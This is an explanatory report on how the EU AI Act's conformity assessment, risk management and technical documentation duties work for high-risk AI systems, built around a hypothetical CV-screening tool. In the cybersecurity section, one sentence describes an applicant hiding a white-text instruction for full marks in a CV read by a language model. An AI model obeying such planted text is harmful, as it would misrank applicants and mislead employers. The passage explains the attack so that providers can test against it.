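# Conformity assessment and mandatory documentation for high-risk AI systems as a model for audit regimes

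## The European law and the product-safety system it is built on

Conformity assessment is the procedure a manufacturer uses to show that a product meets the legal requirements for sale. The European Union has relied on it for decades for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. In 2024 it extended the procedure to artificial intelligence through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. The Act requires a company that develops a "high-risk" AI system, such as software for ranking job applicants, to manage the system's risks, document how it works and demonstrate compliance before selling the system. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

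Governments and companies outside Europe also want AI systems audited, but few have a settled way of doing it. The European procedure is an obvious one to copy because lawmakers have already written it out in detail. Whether others should copy it depends on whether a law that treats AI systems like regulated products can serve as a model for AI audits elsewhere. Judging that requires some knowledge of the older product-safety system, because the AI Act took most of its mechanisms from there, including some that had more to do with trade than with safety.

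### The New Approach of 1985

Until the mid-1980s, European legislators tried to write every technical detail into product laws. They had little confidence in manufacturers' rigour on health and safety, and in a few fields, such as measuring instruments, public authorities issued the certificates of conformity themselves. Every member state had to agree to each law, so legislation passed slowly. Meanwhile, differing national rules kept goods out of neighbouring markets.

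The Council (1985), where the governments of the member states vote on European law, changed the method with a resolution on what it called a new approach. From then on, legislation would state only the essential requirements a product must meet, and standards organisations would work out the technical specifications. For instance, a law might require a machine to keep its user's fingers away from the blade, and a standard would set the width of the gap in the guard.

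Standards stayed voluntary under this scheme, but the Council gave manufacturers a strong reason to follow them by requiring national authorities to presume that a product built to a recognised standard met the essential requirements. A manufacturer that did not follow the standard had to prove compliance another way, which in the 1985 outline meant obtaining an attestation from an independent body.

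Lawyers call this rule the presumption of conformity, and the AI Act keeps it. Only a harmonised standard creates the presumption. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a body such as CEN or CENELEC, the two main European standards organisations, has written at the Commission's request, and whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, and authorities can rebut it. The Council let a member state withdraw a dangerous product from sale even if it had a certificate. The state then had to report whether the maker had broken the requirements or misapplied the standard, or whether the standard itself was flawed.

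The Council also decided that member states could not set up any system of control before sale, except in special sectors. A manufacturer would show conformity with a third party's certificate or test results, or with its own declaration, although a directive could narrow that choice for some products. Authorities would carry out spot checks on goods already on the market.

Much of the reasoning was commercial. The resolution begins with the urgent need to deal with technical barriers to trade, and compulsory inspection by each country would have added another. A government that wants AI audits but is not building a common market does not have this reason to avoid official checks before sale, so it could require them.

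### The framework of 2008

In July 2008 the EU completed the system with the New Legislative Framework. The framework consists of a regulation on accreditation and market surveillance, and a decision that sets out common assessment procedures for later product laws, such as the AI Act, to draw on.

A manufacturer working under the framework designs its product to meet the essential requirements, usually by following harmonised standards, and the product then undergoes a conformity assessment. DG GROW (2024), the Commission department for industry and the single market, describes assessment without a third party as the preferred option for products of low to medium risk. For other products, the law may require the manufacturer to use a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task and "notified" to the Commission. No other outside organisation may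 do this assessment. The preferred way for a notified body to demonstrate its competence is accreditation, in which a national accreditation body assesses it.

Once the assessment is complete, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets all the essential requirements of the relevant legislation, as DG GROW explains, though it is easily mistaken for official approval. Public authorities check products only afterwards, through market surveillance, which can range from reviewing the paperwork to in-depth laboratory tests.

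That last step is important because, where a manufacturer has assessed itself, the market surveillance authority may be the first outsider to examine the product or its file. A country that borrowed the documentation duties would also need an authority able to understand the documents, which is the more expensive half of the system.

Anyone copying this framework may be copying rules that will soon change. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that the Commission's 2026 work programme included reviews of the New Legislative Framework and of the separate regulations on standardisation and market surveillance, grouped together as the "European product act".

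### Who does what under the AI Act

The AI Act keeps most of the roles from product-safety law and renames some of them. The manufacturer's role goes to the provider, which is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work, as an employer does with a recruitment tool. Notified bodies carry out third-party assessments where the Act requires them.

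A distributor, importer or deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. So does a firm that repurposes an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, because that is a high-risk purpose. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

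National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. As a large exception, the Parliament and Council gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model that the provider or another company in its group developed. General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform many different tasks. The AI Office also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems built on a group's own model, including those related to regulated products and many of those that police forces and banks provide.

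The bigger departure from product law is that the AI Act protects fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination, as well as health and safety. National equality bodies and similar authorities can therefore obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. Authorities are also likely to get weaker signals of faults than they do with ordinary products. Someone who buys a dangerous kettle finds out and complains, but an applicant wrongly rejected by a CV-sorting tool did not buy the tool and may never learn that it exists.

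### How a system becomes high-risk

The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk, through existing product law or through a list of sensitive uses.

The product route covers an AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or is itself such a product. It applies only if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives an AI application in robot-assisted surgery as an example.

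The Digital Omnibus narrowed this route. A component now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only adds convenience or improves performance does not count unless a malfunction would put someone in danger. In a surgical robot, a program that keeps the instrument away from an artery would qualify, but one that records operating time for billing would not. The legislators also removed machinery from the Act's direct application. The Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

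An AI system can also be classed as high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists the purposes for which lawmakers consider AI risky, whether or not a physical product is involved. The Commission's overview gives the example of CV-sorting software for recruitment. Other examples are credit scoring, exam scoring and remote biometric identification. The Commission can add uses to the list without a new law, subject to conditions in the Act.

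Under both routes, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This works well enough for a surgical robot but less well for software with a very wide range of uses. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system that its provider presents as broadly useful also counts as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

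The provider decides whether its own system is high-risk, under the supervision of the authorities. For a system listed in Annex III, the provider may conclude that it poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk.

### Conformity assessment, audits and their neighbours

Whether the AI Act requires audits of high-risk AI, as people often say, depends on what they mean by an audit. The same CV-sorting tool can show how these meanings differ.

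The Act defines conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils a particular set of legal requirements. The requirements are fixed, and the result is either yes or no. The provider of the CV-sorting tool carries out the assessment alone, before sale, and finishes by declaring that the tool complies.

Audit is a much looser term. An auditor examines a system or an organisation against a set of criteria, which might come from a statute, a technical standard or the company's own policy, and reports what it finds. This can happen at any time. For example, an employer could commission an audit three years after buying a CV-sorting tool, to learn whether the tool passes over older applicants. The provider's original assessment would neither require nor prevent this.

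Conformity assessment can be a first-party audit, in which an organisation checks itself, or a third-party audit, in which an outside body does the checking. Third-party assessment is rarer than the term "high-risk" might suggest. The Parliament and Council note that, among the uses in Annex III, notified bodies (the outside assessors) currently have a role only for biometric systems. Providers of CV-sorting tools or credit-scoring software assess their own systems. DG GROW described self-assessment as the preferred option for low to medium risk, but the AI Act applies it to most of the uses it labels high-risk. A foreign legislator who copied the procedure would therefore get mostly self-assessment.

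EU law does require third-party audits elsewhere. The Digital Services Act requires the very largest online platforms to undergo independent audits of how they meet their duties. When an AI system is part of such a platform, the Digital Omnibus treats those audits and the platform's own risk assessments as the starting point for examining it. European lawmakers therefore had more than one model of AI oversight available, and they chose the product model for high-risk systems.

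In certification, a third party attests in writing that something meets a standard or legal requirement. Notified bodies issue certificates, but a provider that assesses itself produces only its own declaration, so its customers have no certificate to request.

Licensing goes further, since a public authority must approve a product before anyone may sell it, as drug regulators do with medicines. The 1985 resolution ruled that out for most goods, and under the AI Act the provider of the CV-sorting tool still needs no official's approval to start selling it.

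An impact assessment examines what a system may do to the people it affects in one particular setting. Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which has no passing threshold. Deployers know things that a provider cannot, such as which people the system will affect and what will happen to those it scores badly. The Digital Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of any data protection assessment they have already written, and the AI Office is to supply a questionnaire template.

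### When the duties apply, and to which systems

The original Act would have applied the duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. The dates are now 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

Published summaries give different dates for the amending law's adoption. The European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives 29 May 2026. That cannot be right, because according to the Official Journal the Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

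The Act applies to a high-risk system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Placing a single unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. For example, a company that lawfully sells the first copy of its CV-sorting tool in November 2027 may keep selling the tool to new private customers indefinitely without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays the same.

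How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, uses "substantially modified", which is a separate term in the Act, although a recital to the 2024 text treats the two as equivalent in substance. Vendors often revise their AI software, so many exemptions may be short. The rule still rewards a company for rushing a product out before the deadline and then leaving it unchanged, and it is not obvious that regulators should want to leave old, unrevised systems unexamined.

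Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. AI components of the EU's large-scale databases, which mainly serve border control, visas and asylum, must comply by 31 December 2030 if they were in place before 2 August 2027.

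## What the provider must do and document before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to find its risks, reduce them to an acceptable level and put the evidence in a technical file. Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act contain the requirements for the system, Annex IV lists the contents of the file, and Article 17 adds rules for the company. The Digital Omnibus left most of these requirements unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the changes to these provisions mainly concern sensitive personal data and smaller companies.

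A hypothetical company sells Irish employers a tool that screens CVs for office jobs. The tool compares each CV with the job advertisement, gives the applicant a score out of 100 and shortlists everyone who scores 60 or more. According to the company's sales material, the tool's purpose is to help recruiters decide which applications to read first. The company trained the tool's model on 60,000 old applications that recruiters had marked as suitable or unsuitable for interview.

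### The risk-management cycle

Article 9 requires a "risk management system", which is a process that the provider plans, documents and repeats for as long as the AI system exists.

The provider first identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. For the CV tool, these include lower scores for women, for applicants with foreign qualifications and for people with gaps in their work history because of illness. The provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which would matter if employers used the tool to choose apprentices.

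Next, the provider estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, since the Act defines risk as the combination of the two. It does this for both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour. For example, a busy employer might automatically reject everyone who scores below 60 without reading their CVs. The provider can predict this, so it must assess the risk even if its contract forbids the practice.

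The provider's assessment must also cover any unforeseen risks revealed by experience after sale. A new product has no such experience to draw on, but by the second version the company may have learned from its customers that the tool gives low scores to people returning from military service.

The provider then chooses measures in the order the Act sets. It must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. Where it cannot eliminate a risk, it adds controls as appropriate, and it gives deployers information and sometimes training. A warning in the manual that the tool may undervalue women would therefore not be enough if the company could fix the model.

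Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If an employer shortlists women fairly but then discriminates against them at interview, the provider of the CV-screening tool does not have to address it. Article 9 probably also excludes the risk that most employers in a trade will buy the same tool, so that one low score shuts an applicant out of most jobs in that trade. That could be a serious harm, but no single provider could do much about it.

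The Act does not prescribe a form for recording all this. A common one is a risk register, a table with an entry for each risk. To rate the risks, the company could borrow a method that the Commission offers to EU-funded AI researchers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers rate likelihood and severity separately for each right on four levels, without numeric scores or averaging across rights. A low risk to privacy therefore cannot offset a high risk of discrimination. One entry in the CV company's register might read as follows.

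| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Suitable women score lower than comparable men, and recruiters never read their CVs |
| Right affected | Non-discrimination |
| Suspected cause | Recruiters in the training data marked down career breaks |
| Where it arises | Intended use; worse if an employer rejects low scorers automatically |
| Likelihood before measures | High |
| Severity | High: the applicant loses a chance of work and is unlikely to find out why |
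| Test | Share of women shortlisted divided by share of men shortlisted; must be at least 0.80 |
| Measures | To be chosen after the first test |
| Remaining risk | To be judged after the last test |
| Person responsible | Head of data science |

### A failed test, a correction and a retest

The provider must test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. A metric is what the test measures, and a threshold is the value that counts as a pass.

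The CV company's metric is the ratio in its register, where 1 means the tool shortlists men and women at the same rate. In March, before running any tests, the company writes down the threshold of 0.80 and decides to use 2,000 CVs from men and 2,000 from women, none of which were used to train the model.

The tool shortlists 600 of the men (30%) and 420 of the women (21%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70, so the tool fails.

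Chance alone could produce a gap this large in a small sample, and the Act sets no sample size. With 4,000 CVs, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from 0.63 to 0.78, entirely below the threshold. If the company had tested only 100 men and 100 women and got the same percentages, the interval would have run from 0.43 to 1.14, which would fit both a badly biased tool and one that slightly favoured women.

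To find the cause, the engineers remove one piece of information at a time from the CVs and see how the scores change. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists this method, called ablation, among the evidence that the maker of a recruitment tool could collect. Career breaks account for most of the gap. In the old applications, recruiters had marked applicants down for career breaks, which women had more of, and the model reproduced the pattern.

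The company removes employment dates from the model's inputs, retrains it and tests it again in May. It uses 4,000 new CVs, because a model adjusted until it passes on one set may still fail on another. The tool shortlists 560 men (28%) and 500 women (25%). The ratio is 0.89, with a confidence interval from about 0.81 to 0.99, and the tool passes.

The correction lowered the share of shortlisted people whom recruiters rated suitable from 93% on the first shortlist to 89% on the second. Part of this drop may reflect the recruiters' dislike of career breaks rather than a real decline in suitability. The company accepts the drop and records both figures.

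Finally, the provider must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The company now rates the harm as unlikely but still severe. It accepts the risk on condition that recruiters can also see low-scoring CVs and that the company keeps checking the ratio after sale.

### The provider's choice of metric and threshold

The company chose 0.80 itself. Article 9 requires metrics and thresholds to be appropriate to the system's intended purpose but does not specify any. Technical standards may narrow the choice once they are ready. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, an outline of the AI Office's plans, lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements among those due in 2026.

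A different metric could have reversed the result. Suppose the company had measured what share of the applicants rated suitable by recruiters the tool shortlisted. In the March test, the tool shortlisted 560 of the 700 suitable men and 392 of the 490 suitable women, which is 80% in each case. The ratio on this metric is 1.00, and the company could have sold the uncorrected tool with a test report that showed no disparity.

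Both metrics are respectable, but the second treats the recruiters' ratings as correct, and those ratings caused the problem. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025), a set of documentation templates for the AI Act, reports that the part on bias was particularly hard to draft because various fairness criteria are incompatible with one another. A provider therefore has to choose between them and can pick the one that suits it.

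Fixing the threshold in advance stops a company from lowering it after a bad result, but the protection is limited because providers may also test at any point during development. A company could run informal trials, learn that its tool scores about 0.70 and then set the official threshold at 0.65. An inspector would have to ask how the company chose 0.65.

Article 9 also does not specify who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, or by what standard, so for a self-assessed product such as the CV tool, the provider decides. Other law still applies. As Punzi and colleagues point out, the AI Act operates alongside employment and anti-discrimination law, and a tool that meets its provider's own threshold could still discriminate unlawfully.

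### Data, logs, instructions and human oversight

Article 10 covers the data a provider uses to train, validate and test a model. The provider must know where the data came from, how it labelled and cleaned them and, if they are personal data, why they were originally collected. It must also state its assumptions about what the data measure. The CV company assumed that a recruiter's mark of "suitable" measured suitability. Writing that down might have led somebody to question it before the test failed.

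The data must be relevant to the system's purpose and representative enough for it, with as few errors and gaps as the provider can manage. They must also reflect the place and setting where customers will use the system. If the 60,000 old applications all came from Dublin software firms, the company would have trouble justifying the tool for clerical jobs in rural hospitals. The provider must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take measures against them. If developing a system involves no training, these rules apply only to the test data.

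Checking for bias can require data that EU data protection law restricts. The law's "special categories" of personal data include ethnic origin, religion and health, but not sex. The AI Act lets a provider process special-category data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider must control access to the data, share them with nobody else, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or their retention period has ended.

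The Digital Omnibus moved this permission to a new Article 4a and kept its conditions, but extended it to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk. The European Parliament and Council included deployers because, they reasoned, a deployer's actions can also cause bias. They also made the permission available before the high-risk duties apply, so that providers can look for bias while they prepare.

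Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically while it runs. The logs must help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and they must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, the Act lists what the logs must include at a minimum, such as the start and end of each use. Other providers decide what to log. The CV company might record the model version, the job, each score and each time a recruiter overrode the tool.

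Employers learn about the tool mainly from its instructions for use, which Article 13 governs. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and the circumstances that could lower them. They must also explain foreseeable risks, oversight measures and maintenance. The CV company would warn, for instance, that the tool reads two-column CVs poorly. The instructions have to include results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", so an employer may never see the ratio of 0.89, let alone the earlier 0.70.

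Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

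Much of this depends on small design decisions. A recruiter who sees only the shortlist cannot override a low score, because the shortlist leaves out low-scoring applicants. The CV company therefore adds a view of all applicants and a daily sample of ten low-scoring CVs, though it cannot make recruiters read them. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

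Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, again without giving figures. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Robustness includes coping with errors, such as misreading a scanned CV. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must guard against feedback loops, in which biased output becomes the input for later decisions. The CV tool would create one if it learned from interview results, because only people it had shortlisted would get interviews.

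The cybersecurity requirement covers attacks specific to AI, including tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause errors. If the tool used a language model to read CVs, an applicant could hide an instruction to award full marks in white text on a white page, and the company would need to test for that.

### The nine items in the technical file

Under Article 11, the provider must complete the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The provider must use it to show that the system complies, clearly enough for authorities and notified bodies to check. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, as far as they apply to the system, and smaller firms may supply them on a simplified form. The CV company's file might contain the following.

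| Annex IV item | What it covers | Entry for the CV tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, provider, version, links to other software and hardware, user interface, instructions for use | Version 3.2; ranks applications for office jobs in Ireland; runs inside employers' recruitment software |
| 2. Development | Methods, outside components, design choices and trade-offs, architecture, data, oversight needs, planned changes, tests, cybersecurity | Origin of the 60,000 applications; removal of employment dates and its effect on accuracy; signed reports of the March and May tests |
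| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes, oversight measures | Accuracy for men and women; weak results on two-column CVs; the daily sample of low scorers |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why the metrics suit the system | Reasons for comparing shortlisting rates rather than relying on recruiters' ratings |
| 5. Risk management | Detailed description of the Article 9 process | The register, with the 0.80 threshold and the final judgement on remaining risk |
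| 6. Changes | Relevant changes that the provider makes over the system's life | Differences from version 3.1 |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied or, if none, the solutions used instead | A description of the company's own methods |
| 8. Declaration | Copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Signed copy |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the provider will evaluate performance, including its monitoring plan | Monthly check of the shortlisting ratio |

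The second item is by far the longest. It includes "all test reports", dated and signed by the people responsible, so the company cannot file the successful May test and leave out the failed one. The fourth item requires the company to justify its metric. No item expressly requires it to justify its 0.80 threshold, although a proper account of the risk management process would have to explain that figure.

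A provider whose AI system is part of a product such as a medical device usually writes one file to satisfy both the AI Act and the law on that product. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the AI Act. In those cases, it can limit the matching AI Act duties.

### Who may see the file, and for how long

The provider must keep the file, the declaration of conformity, the quality management documents and any decisions by a notified body available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. The provider must also show the authorities that the system complies if they make a reasoned request. Each member state decides how the documents stay available if the provider goes bankrupt.

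A notified body reads the technical file when it takes part in the assessment, but the CV tool's assessment does not involve one. Equality bodies can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. The Act gives no such access to employers or job applicants. Employers get the instructions for use, and a provider registering its system in the EU database submits a short description and the declaration, but not the technical file. A rejected applicant who suspected bias could not request the document containing the 0.70 test result and would have to persuade an authority to investigate.

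### The quality management system

Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, a set of written policies, procedures and instructions for the whole company. It must cover thirteen aspects, including a compliance strategy, design and testing procedures, data management, incident reporting, and a framework that makes named staff or managers accountable for each aspect.

The technical file describes the product, while the quality management system sets out how the company works. The CV tool's file records that the model scored 0.70 in March and 0.89 in May. The quality management system contains the rule that nobody may release a version without running that test, and it names the manager who can block a release. If the company later launched a tool for choosing whom to promote, it would write a second file but keep the same quality management system. Risk management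 and monitoring after sale belong in both the file and the system.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, describe a start-up certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate attested that the company had processes for governing AI, but its developers still had to work out what each product should log and document. A customer learns little from such a certificate about whether a particular tool treats women fairly.

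Providers may scale the quality management system to their size, as long as their products still comply. Banks and other financial institutions can rely largely on the internal governance rules they already follow under financial services law, but they must add the parts on risk management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

### Model cards, datasheets and safety cases

AI developers had their own forms of documentation before the Act. A model card is a short summary of a model's intended use, performance and limitations. A datasheet describes a dataset, including its purpose, composition and maintenance. Annex IV evidently refers to this second practice, because it requires a description of training data "in terms of datasheets".

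Lucaj and colleagues conclude that neither is enough for the Act, because neither covers a whole system from design to monitoring after sale. A model card for the CV tool could report the model's accuracy for men and women without mentioning the cut-off of 60 or the recruiter's screen, both of which affect who gets an interview. Lucaj and colleagues also reviewed Use Case Cards and AI Cards, two formats that researchers designed with the Act in mind, and judged them not detailed enough.

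A safety case is more demanding in a different way, because it requires an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms use safety cases. They break the main claim into smaller ones and tie each to its evidence, so that a reviewer can look for the weakest part of the argument.

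Annex IV requires much of the same evidence but no such chain of argument. The CV company could fill in all nine items without explaining why a ratio of 0.89 on 4,000 Irish CVs means that the tool will treat women fairly at its next customer. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which breaks the Act's requirements into checkable parts, would partly close this gap by having providers trace design specifications to the risks and requirements behind them. A government that copied Annex IV could also require a written argument, which would be modest extra work for a provider that has already gathered the evidence. The regulator would need staff able to criticise the argument, and finding them is harder than arranging a check that all nine items are present.

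### Whether developers can produce the file

Researchers have only begun to study this, and no provider has had to defend an Annex IV file to an authority, because the duties do not apply yet. In *TechOps*, one of the more practical attempts, Lucaj and colleagues wrote separate templates for data, models and applications, and interviewed fifteen people about them, mostly researchers and developers in industry. They also filled in the templates for a dataset of skin tones, a model that extracts body outlines from photographs, and a high-risk system for safety on construction sites.

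The completed examples contain facts that a later developer would want. The first shows that most people in the dataset had light skin, and the second shows that the model's accuracy varied with body shape. Lucaj and colleagues supplied these examples themselves, so the examples are weak evidence that an ordinary team could do the same. Eight of the fifteen interviewees raised the problem of duplicated information across templates, and seven worried that the templates would overwhelm someone responsible for a single task. The researchers concluded that, in practice, developers would mainly record information their software generates automatically as they code.

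Punzi and colleagues worked with the bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist for a recruitment tool built on another company's language model. The checklist has 94 items and 488 questions, which gives a sense of the provider's workload. One question is which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. Another is whether the provider can see the whole computation behind a score, and the answer depends partly on what the model's supplier discloses. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the checklist with users.

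Answering such questions takes advanced legal and technical knowledge, and *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) notes that few software developers or lawyers have both. Its authors are trying to automate part of the work with a tool that derives requirements from a system's existing documents. They cite an earlier study in which a language model often produced generic requirements. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) looks at teams that build software in short cycles. Its authors knew of no published academic work that had fitted the Act's duties to such teams' routines or evaluated the result with practitioners across different organisations.

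*AIReg-Bench* (2025) suggests what a critical reader would object to. Annotators examined sample documentation and often found that it left continuing risk monitoring to the user, gave weak justifications for unrepresentative data or lacked controls such as a stop button. A language model wrote the samples about fictional systems, so they don't show how often real providers make these mistakes.

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied a start-up where, in November 2025, eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes sorting 14 requirements from the Act by effort and impact. They rated logging as hard work but valuable, because it would let them trace errors that customers reported, and the team later installed a logging platform. They placed technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management among the tasks with high effort and low impact. The developers considered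 the benefits of the documentation beyond compliance "negligible", and seven of the eight agreed that governance requirements compete with product improvements for time.

This was one small firm whose products are not high-risk, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer as well as the researcher. Still, the tasks the developers valued least produce most of what an assessor would read. If other teams feel the same, a regulator who copies these duties can expect developers to keep good logs but write the other documentation grudgingly. It would probably help to draw as much of the file as possible from logs and test reports that developers already keep for their own use, though a person would still need to write the reasons for choosing a metric or accepting a risk.

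## How conformity is assessed, and what happens after sale

Once the technical file for the CV-screening tool is complete, the company that built the tool and wrote the file must check the tool against the law. Some other systems go to an outside body for this check. After sale, every provider must monitor its system, report serious incidents and decide whether an update requires a new assessment.

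### Three systems and their routes to market

The procedure depends mainly on why a system counts as high-risk. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 43*, every use in points 2 to 8 of Annex III goes through internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. Those points include recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. The CV company must therefore use internal control. It may pay an auditor for a second opinion, but the auditor's report cannot replace the company's own assessment.

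Biometric systems, covered by point 1 of Annex III, have different rules. Suppose a second company sells a system that compares faces in a football crowd with photographs of banned supporters. The company may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing. If neither exists, or if the company has followed only part of a standard, it must go to a notified body. If the Commission does not accept part of a standard and publishes it with a restriction, the company needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

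A company that wants to avoid an outside examination therefore has good reason to follow the standards closely. It also has reason to persuade itself that it has followed them, because nobody checks that claim before sale.

A company that needs a notified body can normally choose any one. But if the system is for a police force, an immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, the market surveillance authority does the notified body's work. In these cases a public authority examines the system before sale and supervises it afterwards, which brings this part of the Act close to licensing.

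The third system is software that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays for a radiologist. It is a medical device, and device law already requires a notified body to assess such software. Its maker follows the device procedure, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements in the same assessment. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added an assessment of the maker's quality management system to this procedure. The maker can build the AI Act's rules into the quality system that device law already requires. If a regulated product also has a use listed in Annex III, the product procedure still applies.

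*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of the product laws in this part of the Act take their procedures from a common set of eight modules. The modules date from the 2008 framework and differ in how much of the assessment an outside body does. Medical-device law has its own procedures.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, object that product law determines which products need an outside assessor, and therefore which AI systems count as high-risk, without adequately considering AI-specific risks. A product may need outside assessment because of its voltage or moving parts, which have little to do with how well its software works. They also doubt that all the assessment procedures borrowed from product law suit AI systems. The Digital Omnibus kept the reliance on product law, which spares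 manufacturers a second assessment.

### The three checks of internal control

Annex VI, the *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, is only a few sentences long. The provider must make three checks.

The provider first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. The CV company would go through the thirteen aspects listed there and confirm, for example, that it has a written procedure for reporting incidents and that a named manager can block a release.

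Next, it examines the technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. At this stage, somebody should ask whether 0.80 was a sensible threshold and whether the May test was good enough.

Finally, it verifies that the tool's design and development, and the plans for monitoring it after sale, are consistent with the file. An honest company could easily fail this check. For example, if the file records that version 3.2 passed in May, but an engineer altered the model in June to make it run faster, the file no longer describes the tool on sale. Comparing the file with the developers' own records would reveal the change, which the file alone would not show.

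Annex VI leaves the rest to the company. The people who built the tool can check it themselves, and they do not have to write a separate assessment report. The annex also does not prescribe any new tests.

The Commission can tighten these rules by amending Article 43, without a full legislative procedure, to extend notified-body assessment, in whole or in part, to the other uses in Annex III. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. A government that started with self-assessment could give its regulator the same power, but the regulator would need to collect evidence on self-assessments from the beginning to know when to use that power.

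### What a notified body does

If the stadium company cannot use internal control, *Annex VII* of the Act requires a notified body to examine both the company's quality management system and the product's technical file. The company must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which stops it from applying to several at once and keeping the most favourable answer.

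When the notified body examines the file, it gets full access, where relevant to its task, to the data that the company used to train, validate and test the system, including remote access. It can demand more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. For example, if the stadium company had tested its system only on daylight photographs, the notified body could ask for results from evening games, or film a crowd of volunteers under floodlights and count the false matches.

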